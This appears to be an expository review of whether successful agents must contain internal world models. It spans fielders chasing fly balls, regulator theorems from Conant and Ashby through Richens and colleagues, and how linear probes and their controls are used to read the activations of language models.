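Fielders often run as Chapman's rule predicts. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which successful catchers kept the optical acceleration near zero for most of the run. In a 2009 virtual-reality experiment, Fink and colleagues changed the ball's path in mid-flight, and people adjusted their running to cancel the resulting optical acceleration. They could not have done this if they had computed a landing point at the start and stopped watching the ball.

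But fielders also know when to give up, which the rule doesn't explain. Under the rule, a fielder responds to a nonzero optical acceleration by changing speed. The acceleration can show that a ball is out of reach only if the fielder is already running at top speed and still can't cancel it.

Postma and colleagues tested this with six people experienced in ball sports. A machine fired 96 tennis balls at each of them, some catchable and some not, and they had to call "no" as soon as they judged a ball uncatchable. In the 218 calls the researchers analyzed, the players were moving at an average of 46% of their top speed, and some were standing still. They had exceeded 90% of their top speed at any point before the call in only two cases.

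The experiment had few participants, and it did not check whether each abandoned ball was out of reach. But the players clearly judged their chances by something other than running at full speed and failing to cancel the optical acceleration. They may have used an estimate of the landing point or a visual cue that nobody has identified yet. They may still have steered by Chapman's rule.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested steering itself. They built a rival model in which the fielder continuously predicts when and where the ball will land. At the start of the flight, its estimate of the flight time is

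$$T = \frac{2\,s\,\dot\alpha}{g\,\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the ball's real diameter, $\theta$ is the angle it fills in the fielder's view, and $\dot\alpha$ is the rate at which the elevation angle grows. Dividing $s$ by $\theta$ gives the distance to the ball, and multiplying that distance by $\dot\alpha$ gives the ball's upward speed. Doubling this speed and dividing by $g$ gives the time until the ball comes down. The model estimates the landing point from similar quantities, then steers the fielder there at the average speed needed to arrive in time.

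In ordinary conditions, this model and Chapman's rule (extended to cover sideways movement) predict that the fielder will run in almost the same way. Their predictions differ when gravity changes, because Chapman's rule does not use the value of $g$. If gravity is 10% stronger than a fielder assumes when predicting the flight time, the estimate will be 10% too long.

Aguado and López-Moliner therefore had people chase virtual soccer balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. They varied the ball's size by the same amounts. Each ball started 40 meters away, flew for about 3.5 seconds and landed three meters from the person's starting point, in one of ten directions. It vanished after 90% of its flight. Participants had to keep heading for the landing place and press a button when they thought the ball was back at eye level. They received no feedback. Twelve people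 each completed 900 trials, but Aguado and López-Moliner excluded one person from the analysis because of noisy eye-tracking data.

When the simulated gravity was stronger, people's paths curved more as they ran forward and less as they ran backward. The predictive model reproduced this pattern when its value for gravity was a weighted average, about 19% Earth's gravity and 81% simulated gravity. The simulated fielder that canceled optical acceleration did not reproduce it, even with extra adjustable parameters. Under stronger gravity, people also overestimated how long the ball would take to come down, which fits the predictive model.

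This is good evidence that canceling optical acceleration does not fully explain how people run to catch a ball. The case for the predictive model is weaker. It explained 98% of the variation in running speed in each direction, but the older rule explained 94% to 96%, so most of the evidence for the predictive model comes from how paths changed with gravity. The model also failed to predict gravity's effect on sideways speed. And nobody in the experiment had to catch a real ball by hand, a task where the last moments of feedback matter most.

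The model's success also doesn't show that fielders have an explicit representation of gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner lean toward treating the gravity term as a fact about the environment that limits how well anyone could perform, and they allow that people may pick up the simulated gravity from a combination of visual cues. For years the two accounts were hard to tell apart because researchers tested them under the one gravity where their predictions match.

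### When the object is out of reach of the senses

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks summed up the appeal of feedback with the slogan "the world is its own best model." A robot that can look again at its surroundings doesn't need to store a description of them, which would go out of date anyway.

*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (Wilson and Golonka, 2013) defends a strong form of this view, in which bodies and perception replace complex inner representations. One example is the female cricket, which finds the male of her species with the loudest song. A tube connects her two eardrums, so that the one nearer the song responds more strongly. Each eardrum drives nerve cells that control turning, and she turns toward the more active side. These cells respond best to the song pattern of her own species. Barbara Webb built robots with only these capacities, and they searched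 much as crickets do. Real crickets also set off before they could have heard a whole song, so they probably don't compare complete songs before choosing.

The cricket's method works only while a male is singing. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) replied to arguments like Brooks's by claiming that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent or abstract. Someone planning a route home from the office can't see the house, so something has to carry information over from an earlier time. Picking out everything in a room that belongs to a friend is hard for a different reason. A coat, a book and a bicycle may have nothing visible in common, so very different inputs have to lead to the same inner state.

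The argument is weaker for tasks that require flexible planning about things that no present signal indicates. A shopper can write a list, which keeps the missing information outside the head, and a fielder who briefly loses sight of the ball can keep running at the same speed, but such substitutes are not enough for this kind of planning. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, concedes that attempts to meet the challenge posed by such tasks have failed to convince those who believe in representations, although he thinks that opponents of representations can handle it another way.

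With the virtual soccer balls, a weight of 19% on Earth's gravity best explained how people ran while the ball was visible. When they judged its arrival time after it had vanished, their errors fit a weight of about 50%. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on what they already know about gravity when they can't see the ball. But the two figures come from different tasks, running and timing, so the ball's disappearance may not explain the whole difference.

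Even walking, where the ground is usually in plain view, seems to need some memory. People on rough ground look about 1.5 seconds ahead of where they are stepping (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025, *Computational elements of natural vision*). By the time a foot comes down, the eyes have moved on, so the walker has to remember something about the foothold. Walkers also choose routes that are flatter over about five steps than the alternatives beside them, and they take a longer route to avoid large changes in height. Rothkopf and Hayhoe take this as evidence of planning with internal models. The delay between looking and stepping is good evidence for memory, but the choice of route is less conclusive, because a walker could compare routes while looking at them.

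Feedback is enough if, throughout the task, the system receives a signal showing the direction of its error early enough to correct it, and is able to make the correction. The governor meets this condition as long as its arms respond quickly and gently enough. On more powerful engines, governors could overcorrect repeatedly, so the speed kept swinging above and below its target. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration meets the condition while the ball is visible and close enough to reach by running.

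Othello-GPT does not meet this condition, because it receives no signal during a game that its predicted move is illegal. It can't correct its prediction the way a fielder adjusts his running to reach a ball, so it has to compute which moves are legal from the transcript alone.

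## Theorems that successful agents must contain a model

Several researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. If such a proof held for a strong enough sense of "model", good behavior alone would show that an internal representation exists, and researchers would only have to find it. The proofs differ in their assumptions about the agent and especially in their definitions of "model".

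### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The best-known attempt is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their setup, a system is in some state $S$ that varies at random, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. In a greenhouse, $S$ could be the weather, $R$ the position of the vents and $Z$ the temperature inside. A regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

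$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, whatever that outcome is. By this measure, a regulator that always keeps a greenhouse at 60°C is perfect, even though the heat kills every plant.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a fixed mapping from states to actions, $R = h(S)$. Suppose that half of all days are sunny, and that a greenhouse is always at 20°C on those days. On cloudy days the regulator tosses a coin between two vent positions, which give 20°C and 15°C. The temperature is then 20°C on 75% of days, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always picks the position that gives 20°C, the entropy falls to zero. In general, a regulator that lets chance affect the outcome can lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is already more common. If two vent positions give the same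 temperature, tossing a coin between them does no harm, but the regulator is simpler without the coin, so it takes only one action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system. The title of their paper refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest ones, and they acknowledge that others can be just as successful while being "unnecessarily complex". Richens and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that the mapping can be constant. If the greenhouse stays at 20°C in all weather as long as the vents are shut, nailing them shut makes a perfect regulator. The mapping $h$ sends every kind of weather to "shut", so it counts as a model of the weather, although the vents carry no information about the weather.

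The proof also describes the regulator only by how likely each action is in each state of the system. It doesn't cover how the regulator detects the state or what happens inside the regulator. So it doesn't support Conant and Ashby's conclusions that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology".

### Wentworth's repair

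In 2021 John Wentworth, who studies the mathematics of agents, proposed a version whose extra assumptions rule out the nailed vents. His regulator first gets evidence $X$ about the system and stores a summary, $M$. It then gets a second input, $Y$, which determines its task, and must choose an action using only $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose the mushroom sorter photographs each mushroom, stores a summary and deletes the photograph before it receives its instructions. A one-bit summary was enough when its only task was to discard poisonous mushrooms. But now the owner may instead ask for chanterelles, paying the sorter one dollar for each chanterelle it keeps and charging nine dollars for each other mushroom it keeps. The sorter should then keep a mushroom only if it is more than 90% likely to be a chanterelle. A different charge would give a different threshold, so if the owner could set any charge,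 the summary would have to preserve the probability itself.

Wentworth's result needs three main assumptions:

1. The regulator achieves the highest expected payoff possible.
2. Its summary contains no more information than this requires.
3. The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, at least one task has different best actions.

It follows that two pieces of evidence lead to the same summary exactly when they support the same probabilities:

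$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

If the probabilities are the same in both cases, the same actions are best in every task, and keeping the cases apart would waste memory. If the probabilities differ, some task requires different actions, so the regulator has to distinguish the cases.

"Model" has a substantial meaning here because the summary must be a state model that includes the regulator's uncertainty. But this result depends on the first two assumptions, which trained networks rarely meet. A sorter that kept the whole photograph instead of a summary would also make perfect decisions. The theorem also allows any code that has a separate value for each set of probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe could read the summary.

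### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a narrower result, called the internal model principle, which applies to feedback controllers whose only input is their own error. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle with a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham.

Let $x$ be the difference between a room's temperature and its target. The room follows the equation

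$$x' = -x + u + d$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, $u$ is the heating or cooling that the controller supplies, and $d$ is a constant disturbance, such as sunlight through a window, that the controller can't measure.

One option is to cool the room in proportion to the error, with $u = -kx$. It then settles where $-x - kx + d = 0$, at $x = d/(1+k)$. If $d = 6$ and $k = 2$, the room stays two degrees too warm. A larger $k$ makes the error smaller but never removes it.

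Another option is to give the controller a memory, $z$, that adds up the error over time:

$$z' = x, \qquad u = -kz$$

For any positive $k$, this system settles down. When it does, nothing is changing, so $z' = 0$ and therefore $x = 0$. The room is exactly on target. Setting $x' = 0$ as well gives $kz = d$, or

$$z = \frac{d}{k}$$

With the same numbers, $z$ settles at 3. If the sunlight strengthens to $d = 10$, $z$ rises to 5. Anyone who knows $k$ can read the disturbance from the controller's memory.

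The controller needs some inner state of this kind. Once the room is on target, the controller's input is zero whatever the disturbance, but its output must be $-d$. Two disturbances of different strengths therefore require different outputs from the same input, so the controller's inner state must differ between them.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* sketches a more general argument about how linear controllers like these follow a reference signal. It uses Laplace transforms, which turn differential equations into algebra. The error vanishes only if the combined transform of the controller and the system contains the transform of the signal as a factor. A constant signal and a device that adds up its input both have transforms proportional to $1/s$, so such a device supplies the factor needed to follow a constant. To cancel a steady oscillation, a controller needs a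 part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

This is the most favorable case so far for inferring an inner state from success. The value of $z$ carries information about the disturbance, and the controller uses that information. The value can also be wrong, as when a cloud covers the sun and $z$ stays too high for a while, so the room gets too cold.

But the model is small. Sunlight of 10 and an open window of −4 give the same $z$ as sunlight of 6 alone, so the controller represents at most their sum. It also doesn't contain a transition model of the room. The argument also depends on the error reaching exactly zero. The first controller, which leaves an error of two degrees, has no memory, yet the disturbance can be inferred from its error just as well.

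### Beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they define a model differently. In their sense, a regulator has a model if an observer could consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment.

Take a thermostat with two inner states, on and off. The room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. The thermostat switches off at 22°C and on at 19°C. An observer could interpret it as follows:

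| Thermostat's state | Belief that the observer attributes |
|---|---|
| On | The room is at 19, 20 or 21°C |
| Off | The room is at 20, 21 or 22°C |

If the thermostat is on and its belief is true, the room must be at 20, 21 or 22°C a minute later. A reading of 22°C turns the thermostat off, and the belief for "off" includes 22°C. A reading of 20 or 21°C leaves it on, and the belief for "on" includes both temperatures. So the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would, except that the thermostat does not store the exact reading, which the definition allows. Both beliefs also imply that the room is within the desired range, say 19 to 25°C.

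The general theorem works the same way. A regulator succeeds if there is a set of combined states of regulator and environment, all of them acceptable, that the pair never leaves once it is inside. Call this set $K$. When the regulator is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in K \,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that the pair never leaves $K$ exactly when these beliefs update consistently. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having true beliefs about its environment, and these beliefs imply that its goal is met. They prove this only for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

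The interpretation may be trivial, as Virgo and colleagues show with a doorstop. The doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one change with the clues. The theorem applies to both, so success alone doesn't show which kind of system a regulator is. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and treat the model as belonging to the observer as much as to the regulator. But then the theorem can't meet Ramsey's challenge, because the observer derives the beliefs from the regulator's success, so the beliefs can't explain that success.

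### Agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat has one goal, but Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue a great many. They set their theorem against Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out a transition model of its environment. The queries use only the agent's policy, which is the complete mapping from its past observations and its goal to its actions.

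The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are fixed. There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

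The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the robot goes to find the engineer, this suggests that a repair was less likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. Suppose that a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and a researcher wants to find the probability $P$ that it opens. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

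- start with action $a$, then push the door $N$ times and have it open at most $k$ times
- start with action $b$, then push the door $N$ times and have it open more than $k$ times

The first action commits the robot to one alternative. After that, it can influence the result only by returning to the door and pushing, so it should choose the alternative that is more likely to come true. The table shows the chances for ten pushes if the door opens 30% of the time.

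| $k$ | Opens at most $k$ times | Opens more than $k$ times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | $a$ |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | $a$ |

The researcher repeats the question with increasing $k$ and notes when the robot switches from $b$ to $a$. Here it switches at $k = 3$, which gives the correct probability, 3/10. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.3 would have to make the same choices as this one, because in every row the worse alternative is more than 30% less likely to succeed than the better one.

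When the two alternatives are closer, an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. The number of times the door opens has mean $NP$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. Using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, Richens and colleagues show that the switching point is within $\sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of $NP$. Each push uses two subgoals (reaching the door and pushing it, then the result), and the first action uses one more, so $n = 2N+1$. Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimated probability $\hat P$:

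$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve deeper goals. It can be small even for an agent that fails often, if the agent can handle deep enough goals. For $P = 0.5$, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 from a depth of about 57 when the failure rate is 0.1, and from a depth of about 500 when the failure rate is 0.9.

The proof uses only a small set of either-or questions for each transition, so the agent doesn't need to succeed at every possible goal. Chapman's rule for catching a ball serves one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to a fielder who can only follow that rule. It would start to apply if the fielder also had to choose well between chasing a ball and doing something else, for many different balls and alternatives.

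### Rare events and short-sighted agents

For $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound gives very different guarantees for common and rare events:

| True probability | Maximum error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 212% |

In the second row, the guarantee allows an estimate of zero. A depth of 50 allows 24 pushes. If a door opens only once in a hundred pushes, the chance that it never opens in 24 is about 79%. The best choice is therefore to expect no openings, as it would be for a door that never opens. The same is true for any probability below about 2.8%. For the guarantee to limit the error to a tenth of this door's true probability, the agent would need to handle goals with a depth of about 22,000.

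This matters if the rare event is a disaster. An agent could perform almost perfectly on every goal up to depth 50 without learning that one of its actions breaks the machine one time in a hundred.

The depth can't always be raised without limit. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state and its goal will, at some depth, exceed any limit below 1 on its failure rate. The result doesn't cover agents that use their memory of earlier states. Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately. Success on a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, so an agent can have an accurate model of those steps and a poor model of everything else. Their procedure takes each transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a known environment but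 can't discover an unknown one.

Agents that care only about the next step may need no transition model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveals nothing about the value of any single transition probability. For each set of target states, the agent picks the action most likely to reach it, which doesn't require knowing how likely that is. Any policy would be optimal if all actions happened to have the same effects, whatever those effects were, so the probability of a given transition could be anything from 0 to 1.

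Othello-GPT doesn't choose between long-term goals either, so this theorem gives no reason to expect a transition model inside it.

### A test in a world of 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried each agent using a simpler version of the method.

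With goals of up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 200 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031, but increasing it to 600 didn't reduce the error further.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The method still worked because they did well on average. This is encouraging for applying the method to realistic agents, which will also fail at some things.

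But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen questions can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the agent never chooses at random. Without this assumption, the theorem holds only for failure rates below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, though its choices carry no information. The guarantee is also weaker: for $P = 0.5$, 24 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the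 maximum error rises from about 0.11 to 0.19.

The other assumption is that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without it, even if all states look identical. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as required, even though it can never know whether it is at the door. No agent can do better. The only decision that requires knowledge is the first one, between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$".

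So an agent can be optimal on these goals, and have a policy that contains an accurate transition model, without having any state model. Its policy encodes how likely the door is to open, but the agent doesn't track its own location or whether it has succeeded.

The result depends on defining the goals by the true state of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also break the proof, since random wandering would no longer be optimal. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the researcher can reset the environment and question the agent repeatedly, and they recover a model of how the agent's observations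 change.

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that, to keep achieving its goal when things change, an agent has to take account of whatever influences the result, directly or indirectly.

An agent can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment without knowing what causes what, but it may need that knowledge if the environment can change. Suppose that a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows only how likely they are to come on after each action. But if someone may cut the wire between them, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp switches on the fan or the fan switches on the lamp.

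### An agent that is a lookup table

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, an agent that only looks up its answers could have a policy that encodes a model without ever planning with it.

A world with 20 states and five actions, as in the experiment, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 24 tries at each transition, the method needs 24 questions about each one, one for each $k$ from 0 to 23. A table with 48,000 entries can therefore store the best first action for every question. After looking up its first action, the agent acts at random, which Cifuentes showed is good enough.

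This agent answers every question perfectly, so a researcher can recover all 2,000 probabilities to within the guaranteed error. But the table doesn't contain any of them as a number. For a door that opens half the time, it contains 24 entries: $b$ for every $k$ up to 11, and $a$ from 12 onward. Someone who lined up the entries could infer the probability from where they switch from $b$ to $a$, but the agent just reads one entry and acts on it, without comparing it to the others.

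A planner, by contrast, stores the number 0.5 and uses it to calculate its answer to each question. If a researcher changed the number to 0.2, the planner's switching point would move from 12 to 5, and its answers to seven questions would change together, along with its behavior on any other goal that involved the door. To change the same seven answers in the table, the researcher would have to edit each entry separately, because changing one would not affect the others. The planner's number therefore explains many different choices, as Ramsey's challenge requires, while nothing in the table does.

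The table also shows that a researcher can miss an agent's model by probing its activations during a single run. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations. This is true of its activations across all goals taken together. But while the table agent answers one question, it has retrieved only a single action, $a$ or $b$, so a probe applied then could learn at most one bit about the door. The full transition model is spread over the stored table, which corresponds to a network's parameters, and appears in behavior only over many separate runs.

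A table that covered every goal would be impossible to build. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). An agent of limited size that handled a large share of them would have to reuse the same parts for many goals, and a stored probability is an obvious thing to reuse. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to contain something more like the planner. But the argument depends on a memory limit, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't include. Wentworth's theorem does include such a limit, because it requires that the summary contain nothing unnecessary. Even then, an agent might save memory by using heuristics that work for most of the goals it meets.

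The questions can also fail to reveal a model that exists. An agent that has learned the transition probabilities accurately but plans badly may choose the wrong alternative, and a researcher who relied on its choices would underestimate what it had learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find the model in such a case.

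## What a linear probe shows

Researchers who want to know what a network's activations contain usually start by training a probe on them. If the probe can predict a feature, the feature is decodable. A feature can be decodable even when the network has done nothing to compute it.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Othello-GPT's activations contain the contents of square D4. The procedure has four steps:

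1. Run the network on many games and record the residual stream at one layer after each move.
2. Label each recording with the true contents of D4 at that moment (empty, black or white).
3. Fit the probe's weights to most of the recordings. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on games that played no part in the fitting.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ for each possible answer $k$, then converts these scores into probabilities:

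$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

With 512 activations and three possible answers, this probe has 3 × 513 = 1,539 adjustable numbers. For a quantity such as a latitude, researchers use a regression probe, $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, and choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples. The usual score compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average, $\bar y$:

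$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A probe's $R^2$ is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are only as good as guessing the average. On new data, it can be negative.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 language models. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained regression probes to predict latitude and longitude. On places held out of training, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. Probes for the year a historical figure died scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while probes for locations within New York City scored only between 0.22 and 0.36.

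### Features as directions

It isn't obvious that a weighted sum should be enough to find a city's latitude. The linear representation hypothesis offers a reason, which is that networks encode features as directions in the space of activations. In its weak form, the hypothesis covers only some features. In its strong form it covers all of them, so that activations are approximately a sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

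where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A linear probe then only has to find the right direction and measure how far the activations extend along it.

The weak form has many examples, but the strong form has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. One direction can't capture this arrangement, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. A linear probe can still read each day's two coordinates in the plane of the circle. A feature can therefore be linearly decodable without having its own direction, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the two as different claims.

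Lee and colleagues complain that nobody can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. They propose that researchers name one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset for every claim, and state whether the feature is merely decodable or the network uses it, since a probe can decode features that the network doesn't use. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed internal features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score in the small model Gemma-2-2B. The score fell by more than half, but the model's most likely next word never changed.

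Directions also help explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The table shows the scores that probes along these directions would give.

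| Features present | Score for feature 1 | Score for feature 2 | Score for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature counts as present when its probe's score is above 0.25, the probes are right except when all three features are present. The features then cancel out, and the scores are the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

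Overlap also means that the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction along which the network encodes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. The probe that reads "cat" perfectly is at right angles to the direction for "happy", so happiness has no effect on its score.

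### A probe can do the network's work

Goldstein and Levinstein noted that a probe on Othello-GPT might compute the board position from the list of moves even if the network never did.

Processing a signal can't add information about what the signal represents. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) apply this to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that a model such as BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. If so, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. We would know this before training any probe, so we learn nothing new about the amount of information from a successful probe.

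Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe available, because weaker ones underestimate it. This contradicted the common view that simple probes are better, but the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Advocates of simple probes care about how much work remains before the information is usable. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this "ease of extraction" is worth studying, although they say it is difficult to define. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the effort needed to extract the information as well as the final accuracy.

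A good reason to start with linear probes in a transformer is that attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next part of the network could easily read anything a linear probe can. This makes a linear probe's success more relevant to the network's own computation, but it doesn't show that the network computed the feature or uses it.

### Random labels and untrained networks

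One way to find out how much a probe contributes is to give it a task that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun". In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same everywhere. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English helps with such a task, so the probe has to memorize the tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

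$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes are hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorizing random ones, so their high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, because a word's identity is easy to read from its activations.

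Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is artificial. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. They also see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. These are fair objections to choosing a probe by its selectivity alone, but a researcher who reports 97% accuracy should still report the same probe's accuracy on meaningless labels.

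A control has to test for the specific shortcut that could explain a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases tested on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

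In another comparison, Hewitt and Liang replaced the ELMo layers that combine information across words with untrained ones, but kept the trained word vectors beneath them. A linear probe still predicted the real grammatical tags with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for the trained layer. Most of the accuracy was available from the words themselves, so grammatical tags are a poor test of what ELMo's upper layers learned.

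### Maps from word statistics

A researcher can also train a classifier on the input alone, without the network, which often exposes problems with the data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. In several common test sets, the texts that were in the training data are older than the others. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier with no access to the model can tell the two groups apart, because older and newer texts differ in topic and style.

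*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied an input-only baseline to Gurnee and Tegmark's map. Static word vectors give each word one fixed vector, based on which words tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. No network processes the place name. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on these vectors, on vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, and on the activations of two language models. The table gives the results for 5,984 places that were not used to train the probes.

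| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The names of places in the same region appear alongside similar words. For example, the names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how these patterns of word use produce map-like arrangements in both word vectors and language models.

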